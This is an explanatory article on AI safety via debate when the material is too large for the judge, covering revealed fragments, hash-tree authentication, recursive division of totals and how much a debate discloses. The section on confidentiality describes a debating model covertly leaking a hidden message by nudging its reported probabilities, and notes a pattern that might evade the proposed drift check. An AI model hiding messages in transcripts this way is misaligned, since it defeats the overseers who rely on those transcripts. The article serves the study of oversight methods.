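# AI debate over material too large for the judge to read

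## Questions about material no judge can read in full

AI safety via debate, usually called debate, is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones.

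*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that has carried out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper and its code depend on many decisions that could plausibly have gone another way. The agent may also have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and reported the most surprising one. Even an expert would find such an output very hard to judge directly.

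In the basic game, two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. In a simple version of the reward from the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, if the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. After training a model this way, developers can use its opening answer without running a debate.

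Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. A complete case for either destination would be a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, far too large to read. A debate follows one path through that tree, and if both debaters are strong, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on a rule called precommitment, which requires each debater to state an answer at the outset and keep to it. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her first answer.

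Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since the opponent can win by exposing anything false. They regard it as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. In the post accompanying their paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI also conceded that no theory guarantees that training will reach optimal play or correct statements.

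### The large query

The judge in the holiday debate needs only the debaters' words and general knowledge. Other questions concern a particular body of material, which Irving and colleagues noted may be too large to show to a human, or for a human to comprehend. One of their two examples is the question "Does this picture of the sky support cosmic inflation?", asked about a 10-gigapixel image. Cosmic inflation is the hypothesis that the very early universe expanded extremely fast. The other example is "What is the best article about cats?", with the whole internet as the material. The query is the question together with all the material it concerns.

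Their remedy is to let the debaters reveal small parts of the query as they argue, such as a passage from a webpage or a small region of the image. Each part is called a fragment, and showing one to the judge is called a revelation. A revelation helps only if the debater cannot fake the fragment. The debaters can still make claims, including false ones, about everything the judge has not seen. A budget limits how much they can reveal.

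This remedy is easier to apply to the cat question than to the sky question. If Alice names an article about cats and Bob finds a better one, the judge can reject Alice's answer by comparing the two, however many other articles exist. The sky question has no such obvious fragment to check, because evidence for inflation consists of statistical patterns across the image, and a single patch of sky looks much the same whether or not the pattern is there. To get from the answer to a patch that the judge can inspect, the debaters have to make claims about larger regions, which the judge cannot check by looking.

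A full-HD screen displays 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about two million, so 10 billion pixels fill roughly 4,800 screens. A judge who looked at each screen for ten seconds would need more than 13 hours, without taking breaks or going back to compare regions.

Hospitals already produce images this large. DICOM, the standard for medical imaging, has a guide to digitised microscope slides that describes a typical tissue sample as 20 by 15 millimetres. Scanning that sample at a quarter of a micrometre per pixel produces an image of 80,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 4.8 gigapixels. The guide's extreme case is a larger sample scanned at finer resolution in ten focal planes, with 125 gigapixels in each plane. Viewing one of those planes at ten seconds a screen would take a week without breaks, and viewing all ten would take about 70 days.

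Pathologists instead pan across the slide at low resolution and zoom in on the regions that matter for the diagnosis. At five micrometres per pixel, one of the usual settings for panning, the typical slide shrinks to 12 million pixels, or about six screens. Experts therefore reach verdicts without seeing most of the image in detail, but they choose where to zoom, whereas in a debate two parties who each want to win make that choice. Pathologists can also trust their overview because software computes it mechanically from the full image, which is hard to reproduce for other material. The same method works for sky surveys, but not for the document archive of a large lawsuit or the code base of a large software company. Any summary of those is somebody's account of what they contain, and a debater could dispute it.

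### Too large for which judge

Whether a query is too large depends on the judge. A model judge is limited by its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives about the same size for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

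In a help page for older models, Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. At two minutes a page, a person would need more than 80 hours to read that much. Claude Opus 5.5 processes it for four dollars at Anthropic's list price. A model may still reason poorly about material that fits in its context window, though recent models seem to do better at this than one might fear. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports a score of 95.2% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens. That figure comes from Google and covers only one kind of task.

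Images reach the limit sooner. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives a maximum of 600 images or PDF pages per request for those two models. The 10-gigapixel sky, cut into full-HD images, would need more than eight requests, even if the model registered every pixel, which is a generous assumption.

The internet is too large for any context window, including the debaters'. Debate is usually described as if the debaters see the whole query, which may be roughly right for a few thousand pages or a single image. But a debater that names the best article about cats has searched the internet and read only a tiny fraction of it. For the largest queries, then, the assumption that debaters see everything is an idealisation, and in practice they can search the material better than the judge could.

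Larger context windows also relieve the human judge less than they might seem to. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The model would learn from debates that people had judged, and they suggested testing it by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. Training and testing both need debates short enough for a person to follow. If a model judge reads 2,500 pages itself to reach a verdict, nobody can readily check that verdict against a human one.

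### Large answers, long debates and hard reasoning

A short query can have a very long answer. Irving and colleagues give the example of a request for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the large-scale purchase of bonds by central banks. They use the same method here. Each debater commits to a complete answer at the start, and either debater can then reveal small parts of either answer. If Bob has written something that would have bad consequences, Alice can warn the judge while most of the text stays hidden, provided that the central claim about lying holds. Unlike the sky, a large answer is written by a debater, who can choose where to hide its flaws from the judge.

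The debate itself may also become too long. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can hold only three consecutive statements in mind. In theory such a judge could still succeed, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But they suspected that people judging this way would make more mistakes. A limit on fragments does not keep the debate short, because two debaters can argue for hours about what a single pixel shows. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) try to minimise the judge's reading, which they measure as the number of bits the judge must inspect in the transcript and the input together. By this measure, a transcript can be very long if the judge needs to look at only a little of it.

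Hard reasoning is another separate problem, although the standard example combines it with size. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The debaters have nearly solved the problem of size by narrowing thousands of pages to one line, but the judge still may not know what the words on that line mean.

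A judge can sometimes spot an inconsistency without understanding the terms involved. Suppose both debaters accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows some mathematics but no category theory can see that Alice's position is inconsistent. But Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. They also noted that human reasoning routinely uses concepts that nobody can reduce to mechanical steps. Showing the judge more of the proof would not help with such concepts.

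### Knowing more and reasoning better

Debate is ultimately meant to supervise systems that reason better than their judges. In 2018 researchers had few such systems to test, since most AI models were weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", as they put it, by giving the debaters information the judge could not see and limiting how much of it they could pass on. Their experiment hid an image of a handwritten digit from the judge and let the debaters reveal a few of its pixels. OpenAI described the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale, and each revealed pixel as a stand-in for a point a debater might make in words. Irving and colleagues also suggested an experiment that would hide a Wikipedia page from the judge and let the debaters pass on a single word.

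The substitution has practical advantages. Experimenters know the right answer, so they can measure how often the judge finds it. They can widen or narrow the gap between judge and debaters by changing the budget. They can also assign one debater the false answer to see whether lying helps a debater win, whereas in the original game the debaters choose their own answers and may agree.

These experiments also barely test the debaters' ability to search large material. The rules hide the image from the judge, who would otherwise recognise the digit at a glance, and the debaters can survey the whole image with little effort. With a real 10-gigapixel image or a real archive, finding the fragment that would expose a lie may be most of the work.

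A judge who lacks information differs in some ways from a judge who lacks understanding, and *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes a choice between the two. The researchers tried question-answering tasks in which the debaters had a full text and the judge saw only limited quotes, but they settled on puzzles like those in *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks whether a water level falls, rises or stays the same after something melts. A judge can read such a puzzle in seconds. The researchers chose this kind of puzzle because the concepts needed to solve it are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, a difficulty they thought debate would have to overcome.

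Later experimenters have tried to vary the gaps in ability and knowledge separately. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judge and the debaters are models of different sizes, which creates a gap in ability. The debates are about three fictional worlds, each with a page-length description that the debaters can consult freely. The judge can only ask an oracle a limited number of yes-or-no questions about the worlds, and changing that number changes the gap in knowledge while the models stay the same. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, so any disadvantage is in ability alone.

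*When does debate help a weak judge?* reviews earlier experiments and reports that debate has looked most useful when the judge lacks evidence that the debaters can reveal, and that several studies that hid nothing from a weak judge found small effects or none. This is fairly encouraging for large queries, where the judge's problem is missing evidence. It is weaker support for using debate to supervise systems that reason better than their judges, and experiments that hide an image or text from the judge cannot provide the missing support.

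## What a revealed fragment establishes, and what it does not

Debate works only if a revealed fragment "cannot be a lie", which Irving and colleagues illustrate with a coin. If the judge never sees the coin, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether it landed heads or tails.

Suppose a coin has landed heads, and two debaters can see it but the judge cannot. Alice honestly says it landed heads and describes the face she sees. Bob says it landed tails and describes what an honest debater would have seen in that case. If it had landed tails, Bob would have been the honest one and Alice could have lied in the same way, so the judge would have heard the same two speeches. The judge can therefore only guess, however able the debaters are. Showing the judge the coin solves the problem, because Bob has no tails to show.

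A revelation differs from a claim because it reaches the judge through a channel that the debater cannot tamper with. "This pixel is green" is a claim, even if it is true, until somebody shows the pixel. "The report never mentions the leak" is also a claim, and a single sentence from the report could disprove it but not prove it.

### One pixel behind many claims

Irving and colleagues built a website where three people can play a debate game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Only the two debaters see the photograph. They talk freely and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game. Irving and colleagues suggest assigning the sides at random.

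Irving and colleagues argue that showing the judge only one pixel of a photograph is not a serious limit. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows that this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes the point, and the judge can treat the pixel as green although nobody has shown it. The same holds for each further claim Alice makes, since Bob can win by exposing a single false one. Alice could state the colours of a thousand pixels, and if Bob let them all stand, the judge would in effect have seen a thousand pixels.

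This works because the opponent knows where to look. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a reviewer who has no such opponent and must choose what to check. In its example, an organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule. This exposes a faulty schedule with a probability of at least one divided by the number of requirements. If the schedule has 200 requirements and violates one, the organiser must check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the violation, whereas an opponent who has already found it needs to point it out only once.

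People who played the game and discussed it online found some limits to the concession rule. A liar can make many slightly inaccurate claims, such as calling a medium-grey pixel light grey. A judge who sees only that pixel cannot tell whether the description was fair, and the honest player may prefer to save the only revelation for a bigger lie. One remedy is to make debaters state colours as numbers, which the judge can check against the revealed pixel. This does not help with whiskers, which are good evidence of a cat but are a pattern across many pixels.

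Irving and colleagues illustrate how the game is supposed to go with an exchange in which Alice honestly argues that the animal is a cat and Bob has to argue that it is a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The judge can check the colour from one pixel, but not Alice's interpretation of it as part of a cat's eye.

Bob cannot safely deny that the pixel is green, because Alice could reveal it. Instead, he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass, not the cat's eye. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of her thin rectangle. Bob must then either claim falsely that those pixels are green or invent a reason why the blade stops there, and each invention commits him to claims about more pixels. Eventually they disagree about one pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left, so Alice reveals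 the pixel and wins.

The pixel that ends this debate may well be an ordinary patch of fur. It shows that Bob's account of the picture is false, but it does not itself show a cat. The judge concludes that the animal is a cat because Bob has no other explanation left. To reach that conclusion, the judge must also understand why there would be green above or below the eye if it were really grass.

The game is weak evidence. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once players knew how to play and that the honest player usually won, but they played informally and don't say how many games they played or how often the honest player won. In OpenAI's post, they add that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to construct a detailed lie. Some of the honest player's advantage therefore came from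 this difficulty, which an AI debater might not have if it could generate a complete false picture and answer every question from it.

Irving and colleagues left formal experiments with the game to future work, and none with human players appears to have followed. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a formal test with images, but of a different game. Its debaters are programs that calculate the best move against a trained judge shown 4 of an image's 36 cells. They do not invent stories about grass, so the test gives little evidence about whether such lies fail.

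### How to guarantee that a fragment is genuine

The website for the cat-or-dog game stores the photograph. A debater chooses a position and the software displays the pixel there, so the debater has no chance to alter it. This is the simplest safeguard, and it works whenever a neutral party holds a complete copy and every fragment has an address. For the web, that copy has to be a stored snapshot, because a live page can change between the debater's visit and the judge's, or show different text to different visitors.

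When the material is text, software can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words, as some experiments with hidden texts do. But a quotation of two or three words will match somewhere in almost any long document, and one stitched together from distant sentences can reverse their meaning even if every piece matches. Requiring a minimum length, banning omissions and showing where each quotation appears in the source would prevent most of these problems.

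Sometimes the judge has no copy to consult and trusts nobody else to keep one. Cryptographers have studied a closely related problem. *Refereed delegation of computation*, by Canetti and colleagues, considers a weak client that gives the same computation to several servers it does not trust. The client is guaranteed to find the correct answer if at least one server is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea to judging machine-learning models and names AI debate as related research. Both rely on a weak referee and at least one honest competitor.

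The servers' working memory may be far too large to send to the client. *Specular* (2022) explains that each server instead sends a binding commitment, a short string that commits it to the memory's contents. The server makes this string with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same output.

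For material made of many parts, the usual commitment is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) defines it as a binary tree whose leaves are the hashes of separate blocks of data and whose other nodes are each the hash of the two nodes below. Take a logbook of four pages. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

- h1 = H(page 1), h2 = H(page 2), h3 = H(page 3), h4 = H(page 4)
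- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The judge stores only the root. To reveal page 3, Alice sends the page with h4 and h12. The judge's software hashes the page to get h3, joins it to h4 and hashes the result to get h34, then joins h12 to h34 and hashes again. If the final string equals the stored root, the page is genuine. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the same step-by-step hashing from a single word of a computer's memory up to the root.

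If Alice changed one letter of page 3, its hash would change, and so would every hash above it. She could then match the stored root only by finding a collision. The order in which the software joins the hashes also fixes the page's position, so Alice cannot pass off page 3 as page 1. Pages 1, 2 and 4 stay hidden.

The proof grows slowly with the size of the material, since doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash. If each of the sky image's 10 billion pixels is a leaf, the tree has 34 levels above the leaves, so Alice must send 34 hashes with her pixel, or about 1.1 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. If each leaf is instead a square tile of a million pixels, there are 10,000 leaves and she needs only 14 hashes.

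Somebody still has to compute the root by passing all the material through the hash function. This requires no understanding of the material, so a weak judge's own machine could do it once and then discard the material. Otherwise, each debater can compute a root before the debate. If the two roots match and one debater is honest, the judge can rely on them.

If the roots differ, the debaters hold different copies. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) describes how to find where the copies differ. The judge asks each debater for the two hashes directly below its root, follows the side where they disagree, and repeats this until one leaf remains. In the logbook, the debaters might agree on h12 and differ on h34, then agree on h3 and differ on h4, so page 4 is the disputed page.

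When the dispute is about a computation, the referee can then decide who is right. In *Specular*, the client takes the last state on which both servers agree and carries out the next step itself. In *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed delegation to machine-learning programs, the referee reruns a single operation if necessary. This does not work for a logbook, because a page cannot be recomputed from the page before it. The judge can use the hash tree to find the page on which the copies differ, but has no reason to prefer either copy without a root hash recorded before the dispute began. A court, for instance, could record one on the day it receives an archive.

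### What an authentic fragment leaves open

A verified quotation establishes that a document contains certain words. That may settle a debate about what a contract requires, but in a debate about whether a drug is safe, a genuine quotation from a web page proves only that somebody wrote that it was. Measurements have the same limitation. A genuine pixel from the sky image records the brightness the detector measured in one patch of sky, but dust in our own galaxy can also glow, and the judge cannot tell from the pixel alone which source the light came from.

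The material may also have been false before anybody committed to it. A hash tree built over an altered archive will authenticate the altered pages. Debaters who can publish on the web could plant a page and later quote it. Taking the snapshot before the debaters learn the question makes this harder, though a system that debates similar questions every day could guess which pages would be useful. A digital signature from the publisher would show where a page came from, but the judge would still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

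The surroundings of a fragment can change its meaning. The sentence "The device passed every test" may come from a paragraph that then explains why the tests were worthless. In one round of the cat-or-dog game, a player revealed a dark-grey pixel, with a brightness of 64 on a scale from 0 to 255, and presented it as part of the animal's pupil. The pixel really was that colour, but the opponent revealed a neighbouring pixel with a brightness of about 8, nearly black, to show what the real pupil looked like. This reply worked because the opponent still had a pixel left to reveal. Larger fragments, such as a paragraph or an image tile, include more context but use up more of the budget. Even fragments shown in full context can mislead if a debater picks only those that suit its case.

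The judge must also be able to infer something from the fragment. Probability theory makes the gap easy to see. After seeing a fragment, a judge should update as follows:

odds of cat to dog afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the fragment if cat ÷ probability of the fragment if dog)

Suppose the judge thinks a cat and a dog equally likely, and believes that a green pixel in that position appears in 30% of comparable cat photographs and 10% of dog photographs. Seeing the green pixel makes the odds three to one in favor of a cat, a probability of 75%. A guarantee of authenticity makes the judge certain that the pixel is green, but the judge can't infer anything about the animal from it without estimating the 30% and the 10% from their own knowledge of where cats and dogs are photographed.

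In a pixel debate over a hidden handwritten digit, the debaters establish which points are light and which are dark. Players of the game have objected to pixel debates in general because these facts help only a judge who already knows what digits look like and can rule out a 2 on seeing a light point where no 2 has one. But two debaters arguing about a drug might agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the measurements imply. One might argue that the drug lengthens life by clearing away aged cells, and the other that it shortens life because too many cells die at once. The judge may then need nearly as much expertise as the debaters.

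The problem arises even when the question is whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. One player, arguing honestly for a cat, pointed out that the animal was tortoiseshell and said that dogs cannot have that colouring. A judge who did not know this had only the player's word for it. A liar could have invented a rule about coats and stated it just as confidently, and the judge could not have disproved it from any pixel in the photograph.

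In reply, another participant suggested that the honest debater could sometimes teach the judge, for example by pointing to the relevant section of a textbook. The textbook then becomes part of the query, so the judge can check the rule about coats in the same way as a pixel, provided the textbook is reliable. The participant conceded that some disputed inferences have no such source and offered no solution for them. The theoretical results of Irving and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently sophisticated judge could cope under simple conditions, but they grant that this may fail when AI systems rely on powerful but informal reasoning.

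The objection seems right about what the digit experiments can show. Irving and colleagues trained their judge in advance to recognise digits from a few pixels, which gave it the kind of knowledge that a judge of a new drug would lack. The objection is weaker when a fragment directly contradicts a claim, because a judge needs little expertise to see that a page does not contain the sentence a debater attributed to it.

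### What a debate discloses

Some material, such as medical records or a company's source code, is too confidential for the judge to read, whatever its size. The concession rule removes much of the protection that a small budget of fragments would otherwise give such material, because the judge learns about as much from a thousand unchallenged claims as from a thousand revealed fragments.

A debate can also leak facts unrelated to the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. The verdict is correct, but the judge has also received a message about the cause, which was not in question.

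The simplest mathematical example is a search for any one marked entry in an array. There are two possible arrangements: either the first half of the array holds three quarters of the marked entries, or the second half does. A program that tries positions at random until it finds a marked entry always gives a correct answer. Its answer is also evidence about the arrangement, because it falls in the half with more marked entries three times out of four. If both arrangements were equally likely beforehand, the answer carries about 0.19 bits of information about which one is real.

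Holland and colleagues then study a form of cross-examination in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other can point to one step as wrong. The computation involves chance and human judgment. At each step, the first debater reports the probability that the next bit is a 1, and the protocol draws the bit with that probability. If the opponent objects, the judge samples that step many times and rules against the first debater if the reported probability is off by at least 1/(4d). Here d = 150K, where the constant K measures how far small errors in the human judgments can shift the final result.

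Suppose the first debater wants to leak the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question by adding a small amount Δ to every report if the answer is yes and subtracting Δ if it is no. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest opponent hardly ever has grounds for a successful objection. The debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself returns yes. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed fraction of the information in the hidden answer.

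If K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem guarantees a substantial leak only in very long computations, and it leaves a constant factor unspecified. It also assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99% and that the hidden answer is uncertain beforehand. The leaked information is in the transcript whether or not the judge notices it. A person who glanced at a few steps would see nothing odd, but someone who stored and analysed the transcript could recover the message.

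As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a persistent drift over the last W steps, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. Under this rule, a debater that shifts its reports by 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150, while one that reports honestly and is right still wins with probability at least 3/5. Larger windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more work. Holland and colleagues say the remedy limits the particular strategy they studied and does not make the transcript confidential. A debater that alternated the direction of its shifts in a prearranged pattern would seem to escape detection, because the shifts would cancel out over the window.

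Confidential material may call for a stricter standard, under which the judge learns nothing except that the answer is correct. Cryptographers call this zero knowledge. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether this is possible when the check depends on an oracle, meaning an outside source of answers such as a physician or a laboratory test. In one of their examples, an employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights but has no right to see the medical records a physician would use to judge this.

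They prove that no method works for every such case. Their proof uses an enormous table of random bits, with one row for each possible secret. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is the label of that row. Anyone may look up a bit in the table, but only by giving the label of its row. A cheating debater can pick a row at random, pretend that it is all zeros and send exactly the messages that an honest debater would send if it were. As with the hidden coin, the judge can't tell the two cases apart from the messages alone. The judge can expose the cheat only by looking up bits in that row, which requires knowing its label. Any judge who reliably rejects false claims must therefore learn the secret when the claim is true.

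Adding an opponent does not help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one may tell the judge. If only the debater making the claim knows it, the opponent and the judge can be treated as a single checker, and the argument about the table applies to that checker. Letting the judge work for far longer than the original computation took does not help either.

The result relies on an oracle that behaves like a random function. It shows that some computations cannot be checked privately, so it leaves open that many others can be. It does not cover questions that a computer can settle from the material alone. Cryptographers already have zero-knowledge proofs for such computations, including running neural networks. Where a suitable proof exists, a judge may be able to stop early. Zhang and colleagues find that ending a review once enough checks have passed preserves zero knowledge towards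 a judge who follows the rules, provided the judge's view of the shortened review can be computed efficiently from the full one.

Chiesa and colleagues also show how to get around their impossibility result. If the oracle signs each of its answers, an AI system can collect the signed answers and prove in zero knowledge that it holds a complete and valid set supporting its conclusion. The judge checks the proof without consulting the oracle and sees neither the questions nor the answers. The method needs no opposing debater and assumes only that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

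Chiesa and colleagues conceal each bit with a randomised commitment before placing it in a hash tree, because an ordinary hash tree can reveal a hidden neighbouring value. If the leaf next to a revealed pixel is a single greyscale pixel, the judge receives its hash and can try all 256 possible values until one matches. This precaution does not cover the signer. In their example, the signer is a physician who sees every question put to the oracle, and the employer must trust the physician to sign only genuine judgments and to keep the signing key secret.

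## How a dispute about the whole is reduced to one fragment

A genuine fragment helps the judge only if the debaters can connect it to the question about the whole. Irving and colleagues have the debaters repeatedly divide a disputed claim until it concerns something the judge can check. Their example is the number of primes below a very large number x. The judge can test whether one number is prime but cannot test them all. One debater, Alice, states how many primes lie below x and how many lie below x/2, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

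The procedure works for any total that is the sum of its parts. In each round:

1. The debater who defends the total states a number for each part.
2. The judge checks that these numbers add up to the total. If they don't, that debater loses.
3. The opponent names a part whose number is wrong, and that number becomes the disputed total in the next round.

Once the disputed part is small enough, the judge looks at it. True parts cannot add up to a false total, so a liar who passes the addition check must have stated at least one false number, and the opponent can always pick it. If the total is true, its defender can state true numbers throughout, so a dishonest opponent can only lead the judge to a part where the defender's number is right.

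### Counting galaxies in a 10-gigapixel image

Suppose the question is how many galaxies appear in an image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. Real images of the sky come close to this size. *pop-cosmos* (2026) describes the main mosaic of COSMOS-Web, a James Webb Space Telescope survey, as a rough square 46 arcminutes wide. *COSMOS-Web* (2026), which catalogues about 780,000 galaxies in the survey, gives the finer of its two pixel sizes as 0.03 arcseconds. At that pixel size, the mosaic is about 92,000 pixels wide.

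Suppose the true number in the example is 780,000. Bob gives that answer, but Alice claims 780,020. In each round, Alice divides the disputed square into four equal squares and states a count for each.

| Round | Width of each square (pixels) | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 201,340 | 188,215 | 195,725 | 194,740 | Bottom left has 195,705 |
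| 2 | 25,000 | 48,610 | 49,422 | 47,893 | 49,800 | Top right has 49,402 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 12,118 | 12,507 | 12,386 | 12,411 | Bottom left has 12,366 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 3,051 | 3,140 | 3,097 | 3,098 | Bottom right has 3,078 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 760 | 781 | 794 | 763 | Bottom left has 774 |
| 6 | about 1,560 | 210 | 201 | 186 | 197 | Top left has 190 |
| 7 | about 780 | 46 | 51 | 68 | 45 | Bottom left has 48 |

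Alice's four numbers add up correctly in every round. The judge finally opens the bottom-left square of round 7, which covers 0.006% of the image, and counts 48 galaxies where Alice claimed 68. If Alice had told the truth about all four squares in any round, her numbers would have fallen 20 short of the total she was defending, and she would have lost at once.

The judge has heard 28 numbers from Alice, done seven additions and looked at one tile that fits on a screen. The image has 16,384 such tiles, so a judge who opened one at random would have had a 1 in 16,384 chance of finding the false count. An image with four times the area would need only one more round. Alice could also reach the same tiles in two rounds by dividing the disputed area into 128 parts each time. The judge would then hear 256 numbers, which is manageable if software does the additions.

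Alice's defeat shows that her total is wrong, but Bob's could be wrong too. The certifiable sum protocol in *Refereed Learning* therefore runs the procedure twice, so that each debater has to defend a total against the other. The judge then checks two fragments.

The example also needs a rule for galaxies that lie on the border between two tiles. Without one, Alice could count such a galaxy in both tiles and, whichever Bob challenged, insist that it belonged there. If galaxies were ten pixels across on average, about 2.5% of them would cross a tile edge, and Alice could add almost 20,000 to the total by counting them twice. A simple rule assigns each galaxy to the tile that contains its brightest pixel. If several pixels are equally bright, the rule uses the topmost, and the leftmost of those if there is still a tie. To apply the rule, the judge must also see a narrow margin around the tile.

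The debaters must also agree on what counts as a galaxy. *Do Submillimeter Galaxies Trace Megaparsec Large-scale Structures?* (2026) starts from the same catalogue of more than 780,000 galaxies and keeps 672,655 after filtering out unreliable detections, stars and quasars. The filters remove about 14%, or roughly seven objects in a tile of 48. One filter checks for inconsistencies between space and ground data, which the judge cannot do from a tile alone. The debaters would have to either reveal the matching ground data or agree beforehand on a simpler rule, such as a minimum brightness.

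A few doubtful objects matter because a liar can spread a false total across many tiles. Suppose Alice claims 796,384 galaxies, which is one too many in each tile. Whatever path Bob chooses, it ends at a tile where Alice's count is off by only one, say 49 instead of 48. If the judge cannot decide whether a faint smudge is a galaxy, Alice may get away with her 2% exaggeration. An honest Alice could also lose over the same smudge. The judge could ignore differences of one galaxy per tile, but could not then tell a total of 780,000 from one of 790,000. So the debate can settle the total only to about the same percentage accuracy as the judge can count a single tile.

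### The shortest debate for each form of question

Many questions need far fewer than seven rounds. Irving and colleagues compare debates to logical formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. One debater chooses at each "there is" and the other at each "for every".

| Form of question | How the debaters settle it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Does some page say X? | One debater shows the page | One revelation |
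| Is it true that no page says X? | The opponent shows a counterexample or fails to | At most one revelation |
| Does every chapter contain an error? | The opponent names a chapter and the defender shows an error in it | Two moves |
| Which article is the best? | One debater names an article and the other names a better one | Two moves, then a comparison |
| How many, or what is the average? | Repeated division of the total | Grows with the logarithm of the size |
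| What is the overall impression, or where does a mass of weak evidence point? | No known exact method | Unknown |

When one debater claims that some page says X and the other claims that no page does, the first debater has to show the page. If that debater shows nothing, the judge can conclude that no such page exists, but only as confidently as the judge believes that the debater would have found it if it did. The failure to show anything is strong evidence when the material is a photograph that both debaters can see in full, but much weaker evidence when it is the internet.

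Dividing the material into parts doesn't help with a claim that something is absent from it. If Bob knows which quarter of an archive contains a page that disproves the claim, he probably knows the page and can reveal it. Otherwise, he can't tell which quarter to challenge. Claims of absence can also turn into arguments about wording. For example, Alice says that no report calls the device unsafe, and Bob reveals one that advises against using it near patients. The judge must then decide whether that amounts to calling it unsafe, and seeing more fragments may not help.

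The debate over the best article takes only two moves because the opponent can immediately name a better candidate. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which an AI system answers a question by having a person break it into smaller ones. In its standard form, amplification would need about 20 levels of questions to compare a million articles in pairs, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Debate has this advantage only if the judge can compare any two candidates. A judge who prefers the first article to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first would reject all three. The question may also require counting, as when "best" means the article that the most people have read.

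Irving and colleagues worried about statistical questions. Even the mean of a large data set requires a debate whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The debaters must also specify subsets in a way the judge understands and compute statistics for them.

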